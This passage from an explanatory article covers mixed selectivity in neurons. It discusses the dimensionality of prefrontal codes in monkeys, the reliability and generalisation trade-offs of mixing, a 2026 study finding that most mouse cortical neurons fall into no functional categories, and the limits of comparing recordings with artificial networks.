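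### What a brain might gain from mixing

A neuron that receives input from a population can be approximated as a linear readout, which adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to divide 24 conditions into "fire" and "don't fire". Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these divisions a linear readout of the prefrontal neurons could implement, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality of the code. With enough neurons, the dimensionality reached its maximum of 24. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single variable gave a dimensionality below 8, which corresponds to fewer than 256 divisions.

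To get enough neurons, the researchers created extra ones by swapping the objects' labels. A recorded cell's responses to A, B, C and D could become a new cell's responses to B, D, A and C. This assumes the brain treats the four objects alike on the whole, but the researchers checked that the swapping didn't add artificial dimensions.

They also compared correct trials with mistakes in the recall task, using 121 neurons. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower when the monkeys made mistakes, even though the decoder could still identify both objects as well as on correct trials. The difference remained when they removed the linear part of each neuron's response and became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part. This suggests that the nonlinear part matters for behaviour, but it's only a correlation. The researchers note that variation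 in things unrelated to the task may have disrupted the nonlinear responses.

Mixing may also make a code more reliable. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020), Johnston, Palmer and Freedman considered stimuli with K features, such as shape and colour, that each take one of n values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values, and every such combination has a neuron. For example, an order-1 code has a neuron for red and a neuron for squares, while an order-2 code has a neuron for red squares.

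A stimulus activates C(K, O) neurons, the number of ways to choose O features out of K. Changing one feature replaces C(K − 1, O − 1) of these active neurons with others, so the squared distance between the two patterns is 2C(K − 1, O − 1). Dividing by the number of active neurons, which stands for the energy spent on spikes, gives 2O/K. For the same energy, more mixing therefore puts the closest stimuli further apart, and noise is less likely to turn one into another. For a signal-to-noise ratio S, Johnston and colleagues approximate the error rate as

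N × Q(S/√(2K/O))

where N is the number of nearest neighbours of a stimulus and Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z. With three features, five values each and S = 9, their formulas give the following results.

| Order of the code | Neurons needed | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mixing) | 15 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 3 (full mixing) | 125 | 1 in 80 million |

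The energy here includes only spikes, but keeping more neurons alive also takes energy. Johnston and colleagues found that some mixing was still better than none over a wide range of conditions when they included that energy.

Another drawback of full mixing is that every stimulus is equally far from every other, so errors are random. A line at 90 degrees is as likely to be mistaken for one at 180 degrees as for one at 100. If large mistakes are worse than small ones, a code with less mixing can do better when energy is scarce.

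The same equal distances prevent generalisation. Suppose an animal learns to approach red squares and avoid blue ones. In an order-1 code, the readout can give positive weight to the neuron for red, and the animal will approach red circles as well. With full mixing, a red circle activates a neuron that was silent during training, so training has not adjusted the readout's weight for that neuron.

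Real prefrontal neurons seem to fall between these extremes. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports that when monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same, some neurons responded only to number, some only to the decision, and others to a mix of the two. The population first represented the numbers together with details such as their order. The decision then appeared in a small subspace that did not depend on the numbers, and its code carried over to new pairs.

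### Few categories in mouse cortex

Neurons with mixed selectivity can still fall into distinct types. For example, each cell in an area might mix its variables in one of four ways. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, distinguish this categorical mixing from category-free mixing, where the mixture varies from cell to cell without forming groups.

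The largest test so far is *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy*, which Posani, Wang, Fusi and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They analysed more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible Than We Thought*. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose mice all did the same task, turning a wheel to centre an image on a screen for a reward. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they used different animals, regions and tasks.

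The researchers described each neuron by its pattern of responses during the task and looked for groups of neurons with similar patterns. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that they found groups within the primary sensory areas, but not within other regions. They also found groups when they compared neurons across regions, and could often tell which region a neuron came from. Regions with less specialised neurons had higher-dimensional codes. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, adds that neurons rarely duplicated one another, and quotes Fusi as saying that specialised neurons exist but are "the exceptions".

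A cloud without groups will still contain some neurons that look like specialists. If each neuron weights three variables and the weights are spread evenly across all directions, about 18% of neurons will lie within 20 degrees of an axis, so that a single variable accounts for at least 88% of their squared weights. An experimenter who recorded one of these neurons would see a clear preference, though the neuron would only be at one end of a continuous range. Liam Paninski, one of the study's authors, told The Transmitter that single-electrode experiments can miss quieter neighbours that respond to a range of stimuli, which would make specialists seem more common than they are.

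Defenders of functional types cite rat studies from 2019 and 2021 that found prefrontal neurons tuned to confidence and reward. The new result comes from one fairly simple task. Fusi accepts that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations, and the team wants to test other species and harder tasks. The link between higher brain areas and higher dimensionality may not hold for every task. When monkeys sorted shapes, colours and directions of motion into categories, dimensionality fell as the categories emerged, and the categories were clearest in prefrontal cortex.

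### Limits of the comparison with networks

A researcher can record all 64 components of the example classifier on every sentence, but the mouse data average about 330 neurons per region, and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains roughly 100,000. Rigotti and colleagues had to combine neurons recorded at different times as if they had been recorded together. This method loses any noise the neurons shared, though the researchers found little effect on their decoder.

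A network without deliberate randomness produces the same activations every time it is given the same sentence, but a neuron's spike count varies from trial to trial. A cell that fires at 10 spikes per second produces an average of 8 spikes in 0.8 seconds, typically with a standard deviation of about 3. If another stimulus raises its rate to 12 spikes per second, the average count rises by only about half a standard deviation. Noise of this size can hide a weak preference and make separate groups of neurons look like one continuous spread. The mouse study found groups in the primary sensory areas with the same method, so noise probably doesn't fully explain why they were absent elsewhere.

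None of these studies changed the neurons' activity to see whether behaviour changed too. Rigotti and colleagues removed the neurons' preferences only from the recorded data, after the monkeys had finished the task. Such an analysis can't rule out a code that the brain doesn't use, like the unused spheres in the contestant's network.
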